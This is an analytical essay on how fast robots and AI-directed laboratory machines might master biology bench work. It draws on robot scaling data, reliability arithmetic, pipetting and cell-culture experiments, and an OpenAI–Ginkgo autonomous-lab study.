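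Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) released *EgoDex*, 829 hours of video with precise hand tracking. At the time, it was the largest and most varied collection of skilled human hand work. They noted that manipulation has no data source equivalent to the text on the internet. Nine months later, Zheng and colleagues used 25 times as much video, though most of it had less precise tracking.

They also measured how much the extra data helped. They trained versions of their model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, leaving out the stage with matched human and robot recordings. Then they tested how well each version predicted hand movements in 2,000 videos it hadn't seen. The errors fit a simple formula:

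L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video, presumably in thousands of hours. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. With D in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The fit is very close, although it rests on five points. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about three million hours.

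Real robots improved too. After they were trained on demonstrations of the test tasks, their average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate from these results, with good reason. A straight line through the two scores, with the amount of data on a logarithmic scale, would reach a perfect score at about 170,000 hours, but the score gives partial credit, such as 0.1 for merely picking up the syringe. More importantly, the robot had seen up to 100 demonstrations of each task, so a perfect score would show that it had mastered familiar tasks but would be little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

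In a more relevant experiment, they gave the robot 100 recordings of people doing a task missing from its earlier training, plus one demonstration using the robot itself. It then folded shirts successfully 88% of the time and unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time, with a demonstration set for each of three bottles. This method saves a lot of robot time, but it doesn't suit bespoke tasks, because someone who does a procedure three times a year won't record themselves doing it 100 times.

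*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Thompson, 2024) analysed 327 papers and found that robot performance improves with data, model size and computing power according to power laws, in which multiplying the resources by a given factor brings the same proportional improvement each time. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further improvement takes a larger increase in resources. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Variety also seems to matter more than quantity. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which new objects and surroundings kept improving a robot's ability to generalise, while further demonstrations soon stopped helping. The video Zheng and colleagues used comes mainly from retail, fashion, repair work and food, so a model trained on it would learn from little or no footage of a biology bench.

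A shortage of data would also explain why developers use so little computing power to train robot models. Epoch AI estimated that, as of August 2025, the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1% of the computation used for frontier AI models. That figure includes the computation used to train the language and vision models that developers build on, so the share used for robot training itself is even smaller. The largest robot-specific effort Epoch found used about 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly one five-thousandth of its estimate for the chatbot model Grok 4. Many leading manipulation models come from companies that train far bigger models, so those companies could presumably have used more computation if it had helped. Epoch thinks scarce data and limited hardware are probably why robot models use so little.

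If those limits eased, developers could increase training a hundredfold without waiting for new data centres, and robots might improve abruptly. The estimate is more than a year old and leaves out models whose computation Epoch couldn't work out, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Models have also grown. Michael notes in an August 2026 essay on AI and robotics that Physical Intelligence's first model was built around a network with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In October, Koetsier (2026) reported a model with 50 billion parameters, in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. But a model's size alone doesn't show how much computation was used to train it.

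### From a good video to a good week

Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02 is a four-minute run in which the robot empties and reloads a dishwasher. It performs 61 actions in a row, including closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder said this would be a notable improvement over earlier demonstrations if it happened without human intervention.

One successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails. If each of the 61 actions worked 99% of the time and any failure ruined the run, the robot would finish about 54% of its runs. To finish 90%, it would need each action to work about 99.8% of the time. Robots that notice and fix their mistakes can finish as many runs with less reliable actions, and Figure says its robot does some of this. But a good robot also has to recognise a mistake it can't fix, and a four-minute video is unlikely to include one.

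Longer trials give a better idea of reliability. DYNA Robotics ran a napkin-folding robot for 24 hours without human help, and Rivière and Denain report that it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. This is excellent reliability, but napkins are uniform and easier to fold than clothes. In February 2026, RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* described a laundry robot that ran without human control 92% of the time. At that rate, people would control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. A laundry might accept this, since a badly folded shirt can be folded again.

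Results are much worse across a broad range of chores. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail at 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field. This is consistent with the 99.4% for napkins, because developers choose a task and work on it until the robot does it well, while a broad set contains many tasks that nobody has worked on. The capability test also covers a broad set of tasks, and it adds the difficulties of liquids, sterility and long protocols.

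### Newer models

The most interesting result from the second half of 2026 came from Generalist, a startup that trains one model for many types of robot. Generalist taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. According to *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), the researchers then swapped the brush for a banana or a dustpan, neither of which the robot had been taught to use for this task. It laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. With the dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks on, then lifted the pan and tipped them into the bowl.

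The same model, GEN-1.5, can also attempt a new task after one demonstration, without retraining. A person performs the task in 3 to 12 seconds using a pair of simple hand-held grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called this ability the field's "holy grail" and GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

A robot with this ability could be very useful at a bench, because a biologist would only have to show it a movement once. But Generalist itself compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A few seconds of movement can't teach a robot to grip or control an object from scratch. GEN-1.5 therefore suggests that robots are getting better at combining familiar skills in new ways. Much of bench work may consist of such combinations, but a protocol has many steps, and most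 failures would come from the least familiar ones.

Skills can also carry over between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial UR5e arms, after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade hardware. The UR5e is closely related to the arm that some laboratories use to carry plates. If other skills carry over too, laboratories with different robots could pool their demonstrations.

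Developers still expect to tune models for each application. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence announced in October that outside companies could upload their own data and adapt its latest models, and it describes this adaptation as difficult without such a service. General AI models might take over some of the planning. In Anthropic's tests, such models supervised a robot model by judging its proposed movements. The combination usually did worse than the robot model alone, but the strongest general models helped with tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself.

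### What a trend would imply

Two results look like the start of a trend, but neither can be extrapolated to the capability test. Li reports that the model Generalist released in April 2026, after collecting more than 500,000 hours of data, had an average success rate of 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. The failure rate fell by a factor of 36. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave its models a form of memory that lets them do tasks longer than ten minutes. The first result covers only a few simple tasks, and the second is a single data point.

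Better evidence is hard to get because testing robots is expensive. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and test setups differ between laboratories. RoboArena, a shared testing service, has volunteers compare pairs of models and ranks the models much as chess players are ranked. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this method as economical. However, a ranking shows which model is better, but not how often either succeeds. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also reports that some teams have been gaming the rankings.

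Cotra's organisation, METR, has a measure for software that would also be ideal for robots. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, doubled about every 20 months. Driving is the only physical task for which the write-up gives a rate.

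These rates allow a rough calculation for the laboratory. Suppose that in December 2026 the best robots succeed half the time at unfamiliar tasks that take a person two minutes. This guess is based on ten minutes of robot work at a fifth of human speed, and it may be too high. Suppose also that the capability test consists of protocols with two hours of hands-on work, which is 60 times as long, or about 5.9 doublings. Technicians succeed more than half the time, so the robot would also need to be more reliable than that. On METR's software tasks, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling in length, so 90% success requires a 50% horizon nearly 13 times as long as the task, which adds about 3.7 doublings.

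| Doubling time | Robot reaches 50% success | Robot reaches 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as in recent software | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months, as in software since 2019 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 20 months, as in Tesla's self-driving | Late 2036 | Late 2042 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date for 90% success by almost 13 years, far more than any plausible change in the other assumptions would at the faster rates. Driving is the more natural comparison because it happens in the physical world and data about rare situations is hard to get. But a robot can practise on a table all day without endangering anybody, and GEN-1 improved much faster than anything in driving. A rate between the two seems more likely than either extreme, and it would put the end of the capability stage in the 2030s.

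The trend might not exist. METR says that even its software trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. At the bench, a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Pipetting for two hours could be easier for a robot than separating two layers of tissue for ten seconds. METR also found that AI models answer questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so the measure doesn't work in some fields.

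Progress could be slower or faster than extrapolation suggests. If robots need touch and nobody has collected touch data, progress could stall after the easier tasks. Michael argues that progress could also be much faster than any trend in robot data suggests, if general AI models found a way to train robots with less data.

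## What biology bench work adds to the difficulty

The time-horizon calculation treated a two-hour protocol as ordinary handwork that lasts longer. But bench work is also harder than folding or tidying for reasons unrelated to length. The material is often a few drops of clear liquid, it may be alive, and a robot can ruin it without any visible sign. Robots that were good at general manipulation would probably still fail the capability test for a while.

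### Pipetting

A micropipette is a hand-held tool for moving small, exact volumes of liquid. The user sets the volume on a dial, pushes a disposable tip onto the end, presses a plunger with the thumb, lowers the tip into the liquid and lets the plunger rise. Pressing the plunger again pushes the liquid out. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that the result depends on the position of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the plunger and the temperature and humidity of the room. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette correctly.

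Even getting the pipette tip into the right place is hard for a robot. In *RoboCulture*, Angers, Darvish and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem with a seven-jointed arm at the University of Toronto. The arm's sensors give the position of its gripper, but the gripper holds the pipette slightly differently each time, and a small difference at the grip can become a large one at the tip. The wells are only 9 millimetres wide. The researchers therefore programmed the robot to find the tip and the well in the same camera image and move until they lined up. With the plate in six random positions, the tip entered the well cleanly in 92.4% of 576 attempts. When the tip hit the rim, the robot detected the extra force and tried again. These retries succeeded after 38 of the 44 misses, raising the success rate to 99%.

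The robot changed tips by feel, because the pipette blocked the camera's view of the new tip. It pressed down and moved the pipette in a small spiral until the force dropped, which meant the pipette was in the tip's opening. This worked in all 36 attempts and took about nine seconds each time. The robot's volumes were about as consistent as those of four experienced people at 0.2 and 1 millilitre, and more consistent at 5 millilitres.

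This is a very good result, but the researchers had built a motorised pipette to suit the gripper, and 0.2 millilitres (200 microlitres) is a lot of liquid. The drug screen described earlier used 25 to 200 times less, between 1 and 8 microlitres of compound per well. A droplet clinging to the outside of the tip hardly matters at 200 microlitres but could double a dose of 1 microlitre.

Shao, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTrack*, also avoided the plunger by using an electronic pipette that a computer triggers over the network. After one recorded demonstration, the robot had to pick up the pipette, move liquid between two vials in new positions and put the pipette back. It succeeded in all 10 trials with a clear view and in 7 of 10 when something temporarily blocked it. In one failure, a sheet of paper covered the second vial. After someone removed the paper, the software kept tracking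 points on the table beside the vial, and the pipette missed. The vials had coloured rings around them, and the Toronto robot relied on printed markers to find some of its equipment, so neither set-up would meet the capability test's condition of an unmodified laboratory.

Robot hands do worse so far. In *FACT*, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two five-fingered hands with force sensors in the fingertips, and it completed a pipetting task in 4 of 10 trials. In another task, it had to turn a pipette's dial from 420 to 400 microlitres. It engaged the dial in 5 of 10 trials, and 4 of those ended within 4 microlitres of the target. The average error across the 5 was 6.4 microlitres, so the remaining trial must have been off by at least 16 microlitres on a 20-microlitre adjustment.

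Clear liquids in clear plastic are also hard for robots to see, because cameras have few edges to detect and the plastic reflects light. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) reports tests with robot hardware costing $800 to $850. Overexposing the camera images cut the robot's success at putting a small sample tube in a rack from 40% to 32%. Training the model on artificially darkened and brightened images raised success to 72% under the same overexposure. More varied training therefore seems able to solve most of the glare problem. Changes in the liquid itself may be harder to see. *Rise of the Robochemist* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots struggle to notice a liquid starting to boil or crystals forming, which a chemist sees immediately.

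### Fragile, sterile and living samples

Some samples look the same after they are damaged. Olvera writes that a trembling hand can shear some strands of DNA, and that moving a liquid can create enough local heat to damage some proteins. The protocol may include only an instruction to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the molecule, the volume, the liquid and the pipette.

Sterile technique means keeping stray microbes out of a sample, because a single bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours. A clean pipette tip looks the same as one that has just brushed against a sleeve, so a robot has to keep track of everything its tools have touched. Experienced people can sometimes smell a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope, but none of the robots tested here can smell.

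Living material also doesn't grow on a fixed schedule. In the Toronto group's main experiment, the robot grew yeast for 15 hours. Every five minutes it stopped the shaking platform, photographed the wells and updated a growth curve, which showed when the yeast had filled a well and needed splitting into fresh ones. A preset splitting time would have been right for at most one of the three groups of wells. The densest wells were ready after 6.5 hours and the middle group after 8. The thinnest still weren't full at 12 hours, when the researchers ran out of time and told the robot to split them anyway.

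A person prepared the plate for this experiment and, as a safety precaution, started the splitting by hand, so calling it fully autonomous, as Angers and colleagues do, is generous. The wells without yeast stayed clear, so contamination was unlikely, but yeast is hardy, and many cell cultures need daily care for weeks. The robot's camera guidance also works only in a flat plane. Delicate three-dimensional tissues need a pipette that can approach at an angle. A robot arm could do this in principle, but most liquid handlers can't.

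### Caps, lids and unfamiliar instruments

Biologists spend a lot of time opening and closing things. The low-cost arms closed a centrifuge lid in every trial but opened it in only 57%, because opening it meant releasing a catch. They put a tube into the centrifuge in 48% of trials, unscrewed a tube's cap in 55% and tightened it in 33%. Both cap tasks require one hand to hold the tube and another to turn the cap, and tightening requires enough force to seal the tube without cracking the plastic.

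Tests of opening test-tube caps also provide some evidence on whether robots need touch. Cao and colleagues trained their model on about 2,000 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves that measured force. The robot then opened caps in 8 of 10 trials. When the researchers left the force readings out of the recordings, it opened none. Pipetting successes also fell, from 4 in 10 trials to 2, but that difference could easily be chance. The drop in cap opening is hard to explain by chance and shows that force data helped this robot a great deal, though a different robot might learn to open caps by sight.

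Laboratory equipment also varies widely. Nautilus gives an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 distinct scientific instruments in use, of which companies have automated only a few hundred. A robot can't practise on all of them beforehand, so it has to work out how to use some of them on the spot.

In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) control of a small arm instead of training a robot model. They typed "Lift the bottle cap." In one laboratory, the agent wrote a program to find the white cap above the pink liquid and made small test movements to learn how the arm's motion changed the camera images. It missed the cap three times, then turned the arm and gripped it. The whole process took 49 minutes, and it took 62 in a second laboratory with a different gripper and cameras. A robot foundation model fine-tuned on demonstrations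 from the second laboratory worked there but failed in the first.

An hour is very slow for one bottle cap, but the agent keeps the program afterwards. It later repeated another task, opening an incubator door, in under three and a half minutes. It opened the door in only one of the two laboratories, and the researchers haven't tested long workflows. Still, this test is closer than most of the others to what a bespoke task requires, because a biologist could describe the job in words and leave the robot to adapt.

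### Getting a mouse ready for surgery

Brain surgery on mice combines most of these difficulties. Neuroscientists implant tiny lenses to watch neurons deep in the brain. After anaesthetising the mouse, the surgeon fixes its head in a stereotaxic frame, which holds the skull still so that brain regions can be located by measuring from landmarks. Two metal bars grip the skull at ridges near the ears, and the front teeth hook over a bite bar. An error of a few millimetres in the head's position ruins the experiment.

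Beginners fumble with the limp mouse while trying not to hurt it. If the anaesthetic starts to wear off, they have to carry the animal back to the anaesthetic chamber and begin again. It can take them half an hour to get the head into the frame so that surgery can start. A robot would have to handle the soft body before the anaesthetic wore off, and its developers couldn't let it fail thousands of times, the way they can with napkins.

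Next the surgeon finds the bregma, a point where two of the skull's seams meet, and measures from it to the target. "Everyone's bregma is different," says Grace Chahyadinata, the Harvard graduate student. She told Nautilus that she goes "based on vibes" and sometimes just sees that she should aim a little further to one side. When she tried to train an undergraduate, she had trouble explaining how she knew. A robot might do better than a person at this part, since it could measure each skull more precisely. Getting the mouse into the frame looks harder to automate than choosing where to drill.

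### How much skill protocols leave out

Chahyadinata's "vibes" are tacit knowledge, skill that practitioners have but that written protocols leave out. Some of the omissions are just steps too obvious to write down, and software can already fill in many of these. *ProtoAct* (2026) describes a system that turns cell-culture protocols into lists of robot actions. In one protocol, one language model left out the step of removing the washing solution until the researchers gave it worked examples. The best model's lists scored 0.95 against lists made by people, where 1 is a perfect match.

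Models are worse at specifying what should be true before and after each action than at specifying the action itself. In the tests with low-cost arms, which used a different set of protocols, the best model scored 0.71 for the actions, 0.44 for the conditions before them and 0.46 for the conditions after. A robot needs these conditions to check its own work.

Other tacit knowledge is about how to move. Michelle Lee of Medra gives the example of touching the pipette tip to the wall of the container first, and Olvera that of angling the tip away from the wall to avoid contamination. Either can be right, depending on the step, and the protocol may not mention it. Michelle Lee wants biologists to teach a robot as they would teach an assistant, by watching it work and telling it to stop, try again or go deeper.

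People disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Olvera regards it as a real but not permanent barrier, which biologists get past through years of failed attempts under a mentor. Engineers can tune an automated system to handle a particular reagent, although experts currently have to retune it for each new workflow. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually take over this kind of skill.

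A commenter on the essay who has worked with DNA calls its account "a slight exaggeration". The commenter says basic hand-eye coordination and knowing how to use a micropipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions. DNA usually sits in a solution that protects it. First-year chemistry students learn that a bubble can spoil a light-absorption reading.

The two views are largely compatible, because Olvera's examples are mostly difficult cases and the commenter is talking about the usual ones. But the commenter has human beginners in mind, and the point is less reassuring about robots, which don't start with a person's hand-eye coordination. If the commenter is right, a robot with good general manipulation could learn most bench work quickly. It would still have to get through the hardest step of each protocol, because failing one delicate step can ruin an otherwise easy procedure.

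### Why long protocols fail

The chance of completing a 50-step protocol is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power, if a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. This is the same arithmetic as for the 61-action dishwasher run.

| Success rate per step | What happens after a failure | Protocols completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Nothing | 8% |
| 99% | Nothing | 61% |
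| 99.9% | Nothing | 95% |
| 99% | Robot catches 80% of failures and retries once | 90% |
| 99% | Robot catches 95% of failures and retries once | 97% |

In the fourth row, a step succeeds either on the first attempt or on a second attempt after the robot catches the failure, so its success rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 99.79%. That leaves about 21 failures in 10,000 steps. In 20 of them, the robot doesn't notice the error, and in roughly one, the second attempt also fails. Making the second attempt perfect would therefore raise the overall rate by less than half a percentage point, while catching more errors would raise it a lot.

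Undetected errors also do more damage. A robot that detects a spill can stop, but one that doesn't may spend a week feeding dead cells or even produce a believable wrong result. The calculation also assumes that the robot can repair any error it catches, which isn't true if it has dropped the only sample.

The Toronto robot could detect its misses because hitting the rim of a well produces a force, but many errors produce no such force. The best visual checker in *BioProVLA-Agent* judged 62 of 75 images correctly, including 29 of 36 taken after an action. It was checking for visible conditions, such as whether a lid was closed, and a camera would not show that a few bacteria had contaminated a sample.

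Real failures aren't independent either. The Toronto robot missed no wells on one plate and 14 of 96 on another, which is too uneven to be just luck. When failures cluster, more runs are flawless than the formula predicts. With a final success rate of 99% per well, independent failures would give the robot about a 37% chance of filling every well on a plate, and it did so on three plates out of six. But clustering also makes retries less useful, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a badly calibrated camera, may still be there on the second attempt.

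To match a technician who completes 90% of 50-step protocols, a robot can leave an uncorrected error in no more than about one step in 500. Robots usually do much worse than that, even with retries. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites home tests in which robots that retried when a checker reported a failure succeeded at about 90% of single tasks in homes they hadn't seen. If a robot were 90% reliable at each step, it would complete about one 50-step protocol in 200.

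### What robots have done in wet-laboratory tests

Much of the recent work takes place in simulation, where failures do no harm. In *Pipette*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated biology laboratory with 12 tasks and trained three robot models on 30 demonstrations per task. They then replayed the demonstrations with different lighting, camera positions and speeds, and added the successful replays to the training data. The best model's average success rate rose from 40.4% to 71.8%.

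Precise placement remained difficult. With the extra data, no model put a tube on a balance in more than 27% of attempts, and one model's success rate fell from 58% to 3%. The robot has to grip the tube from the side, because the next step is often pouring, and stand it upright with nothing to support it, so a slight error knocks it over.

Success rates in simulation can overstate how well a real robot would do. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the best model opened the centrifuge lid 99% of the time, compared with 57% for the real low-cost arms. The simulated lid swings open by itself once the gripper reaches a button, whereas the real robot had to release the catch and lift the lid. The real robot was also a much cheaper machine, so the simplified lid may not explain the whole gap.

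In another simulated test, *LabVLA* (2026) reports an average of 71.1% on six tasks, including pouring and pressing buttons, and 70.0% in unfamiliar settings. The small drop is encouraging because new settings usually reduce performance much more.

| Source | Setting | Tasks and trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulation | 12 tasks | 71.8% on average for the best model |
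| *LabVLA* | Simulation | 6 tasks | 71.1%, or 70.0% in unfamiliar settings |
| *ProtoAct* | Simulation | 5 tasks, 100 trials each | 34% to 98%, depending on task and model |
| *BioProVLA-Agent* | Real, low-cost arms | 15 tasks, three rounds of trials each | 33% (tightening a cap) to 100% (closing a centrifuge) |
| Angers and colleagues | Real arm, motorised pipette | 576 well insertions | 99% after retries |
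| Cao and colleagues | Real, two five-fingered hands | 10 trials per task | Pipetting 40%, tube cap 80%, flip cap 50% |
| Shao and colleagues | Real arm, electronic pipette | 20 liquid transfers | 85% |
| Oikawa and colleagues | Real arm, coding agent | Dish lid, bottle cap, incubator door | All three, but the door in only one of two laboratories |

The robots that did best on real liquid handling used special pipettes and did a narrow set of operations. Those that attempted a wider range often failed. Most had also trained on demonstrations of the tasks they were tested on, which the capability test forbids.

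Combining steps lowers the success rates further. When the low-cost arms had to open the centrifuge, insert a tube and close the lid, they completed 57% of the steps. Multiplying the success rates for the three separate steps suggests that they would complete all three in only about 27% of runs.

Larger systems handle longer procedures with more human help. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a platform with four robot arms for handling liquids, opening containers, growing cells and photographing them, plus a mobile robot for transport. People still oversaw preparation, handoffs and error recovery, and researchers did the drug testing themselves. *BioAgent-World* (2026) reports a simulated procedure that included carrying tubes between workstations, capping them and pipetting. A real robot then carried out the same sequence of skills. A related system in *BioAgent* (2026) learns skills that a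 protocol needs and the robot lacks. It also chooses how to recover from a failure based on the state of the experiment, which is the kind of recovery robots need most, according to the arithmetic.

### How much time this could add

Nobody has measured how long it takes to get from good general manipulation to reliable bench work, so any figure is a judgement. Two years from the date when robots can reliably do unfamiliar household tasks seems a reasonable central estimate, with an 80% interval from about three months to six years. If that date were August 2032, the Metaculus median for a general household robot, a robot would pass the capability test around 2034. Adding all of the extra time to the dates from the time-horizon calculation would count some of the difficulty twice, because that calculation already allowed for two-hour protocols and 90% reliability.

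The gap between good household robots and laboratory robots could be very short because people are already working on laboratory robots and won't wait for household robots to be finished. One demonstration was enough for a fairly reliable liquid transfer, and language models already contain a lot of information about protocols. If the commenter is right about ordinary solutions, and the test set consists mainly of common techniques, a good household robot might need only a few months of extra training.

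It could also take many years. Robots may need large amounts of force data from real benches, and some errors will remain invisible until the cells die. If a mistake takes five days to show up and developers need 100 rounds of correction, one after another, the waiting alone takes 500 days. They can shorten this by running many cultures at once, but they can't make the cells grow faster.

Better error detection would probably save the most time. A balance under the plate could show whether a robot had dispensed the right amount, and a few wells without cells could reveal contamination early. Recordings of technicians at work would also help, especially if they wore force-sensing gloves, since the existing 2,000 hours cover all sorts of handwork. Zhu and colleagues recommend having chemists operate robots remotely, which would let the chemists handle delicate steps straight away and would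 record the small adjustments that automated systems usually leave out of their logs.

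## Specialised laboratory machines directed by AI models

Laboratories might be able to automate much more of their work without waiting for dexterous robots. Specialised machines already pipette, incubate and measure well. An AI model could write their instructions, and a track or a simple arm could carry samples between them. The system would not have to tighten a cap or hold a limp mouse, but it could only do procedures that fit its machines.

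### The OpenAI and Ginkgo study

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a joint experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds and runs automated laboratories. The experiment used cell-free protein synthesis, in which researchers break cells open and use the contents to make a protein from DNA. The mixture also needs salts, sugars, amino acids and sources of energy, which can be combined in a vast number of ways. The team used GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for a recipe that made a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

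GPT-5 designed each experiment as a plate of 384 wells, with 78 mixtures in four wells each, plus controls. Software rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients or volumes the machines couldn't dispense, and converted the rest into machine commands. Ginkgo's laboratory consists of carts, each with one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track that carries plates between them. The machines filled the wells, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates.

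In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Six main rounds accounted for 29,527 of the mixtures and 480 of the plates. The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 baseline from a recipe that a Stanford group had published in August 2025. The yield was also 27% higher.

GPT-5 was not solely responsible for this result. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis software and the Stanford paper, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The study didn't test whether people or ordinary optimisation software would have done as well with the same machines. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work, and R&D World notes that Ginkgo sells the equipment.

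People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, and the researchers deliberately did not let GPT-5 write them. Staff also grew bacteria and broke them open, mixed the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Smith and colleagues credit eight people with preparing the cell extract, eight with loading supplies and doing manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. The $422 figure also comes from tests that staff did by hand in 2-millilitre tubes.

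Two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total volume exceeded the 20-microlitre limit. This is probably the incident that OpenAI's Joy Jiao describes in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. She says GPT-5 tried to fit in as many new ingredients as it could and set the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. In the other plate, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

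Two errors in 480 is a low rate, but it excludes designs that the checking software rejected. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the checks.

The study shows that an AI model can choose good recipes within a workflow that people have already built, but bespoke tasks usually need a new workflow. NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, interviewed experts for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). The experts called cloud laboratories largely "monomodular" because they can automate specific workflows but can't switch flexibly among all the tasks a human researcher does.

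### When automating a protocol pays

According to Mahajan, whose essay supplied the drug-screen example, the main obstacle to setting up a new workflow is cost. Automation engineers gave him the impression that existing machines could automate nearly everything in an average wet laboratory if there were unlimited engineers to set them up. Engineers can often set up a protocol in a few hours, though a very strange one might take weeks. But most protocols change too often, or run too few times, to justify the effort.

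Mahajan supposes that an engineer needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to set up a moderately complex protocol. That $4,000 setup cost would be 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs, but $80 a run over 50 runs, in which case a person might as well do the work.

The same sum can be done in hours:

runs needed to break even = hours of set-up ÷ hours saved per run

If set-up takes 40 hours and automation saves 2 hours a run, it breaks even after 20 runs. If set-up takes 2 hours, it breaks even after one. A biologist who does a procedure three times would therefore lose 34 hours by automating it with the 40-hour set-up, but save 4 hours with the 2-hour set-up. AI-written instructions could therefore matter most for bespoke tasks, which almost never reach 20 identical runs.

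This assumes that the machines save two hours. Somebody may still have to thaw samples, mix reagents, load plates and clean up. If that work takes an hour and a half, the saving falls to half an hour.

| Set-up | Time saved per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2 hours | 20 |
| 40 hours | 30 minutes | 80 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4 |

If a machine takes two hours to set up, the time spent loading and cleaning it can determine whether a task done three times is worth automating. Mistakes also reduce the time saved. If a sample took ten hours to prepare, and an AI-written script is 10 percentage points more likely than a technician to ruin it, the expected loss is one hour per run, which would halve a two-hour saving.

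Better instructions also don't make chemicals or plastic plates cheaper, and Smith and colleagues say these supplies make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive Jason Kelly says reagents account for less than 5% of research spending now and would account for 90% if robots did the work. He thinks laboratories would then get about ten times as much data per dollar. However, Kelly's company sells the robots, and it isn't clear how he counts the cost of buying them.

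### How well AI models translate protocols

AI models can already write usable instructions for some common procedures. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that language models could write valid liquid-handler scripts with the right steps for Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA. Less standard protocols are harder, partly because their written versions contain mistakes and gaps.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that deals with these problems in stages. It first looks for errors in the protocol and tries to correct them. It then turns the text into a network of operations, recording which material goes where and which steps depend on others. For example, an instruction to add 100 microlitres of blue dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are occupied. The system groups related actions, assigns each group to one of 45 devices,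 or to a person if no device can do it, and writes the code. Finally, it checks the code against the device's limits and runs it in a simulator if there is one.

The system assigned 74.7% of the groups correctly. For groups that a machine should do, its code passed the checks 63.3% of the time. Two other AI models gave the code an average score of 53.8 out of 100 for how faithfully it carried out the intended experiment. The best scores from general AI models working without this system were 63.2%, 50.4% and 46.4 on the same three measures.

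At these rates, an engineer would still have a lot to correct. If a protocol had five groups of machine steps and each passed or failed independently, all five would pass the checks only about 10% of the time. Correcting a draft is usually quicker than starting from nothing, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much time the system saves, and they haven't tried it in a real laboratory. The scores will probably rise quickly. The system ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored only 29.4% on the code checks by itself, so the same system should score higher with a stronger model.

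The system was better at noticing errors in protocols than at fixing them. When the researchers deleted an essential step, it correctly identified the type of error 93.8% of the time, but its repairs scored only 44.4 out of 100. Its repair score was somewhat higher, at 55.5, on real mistakes in protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

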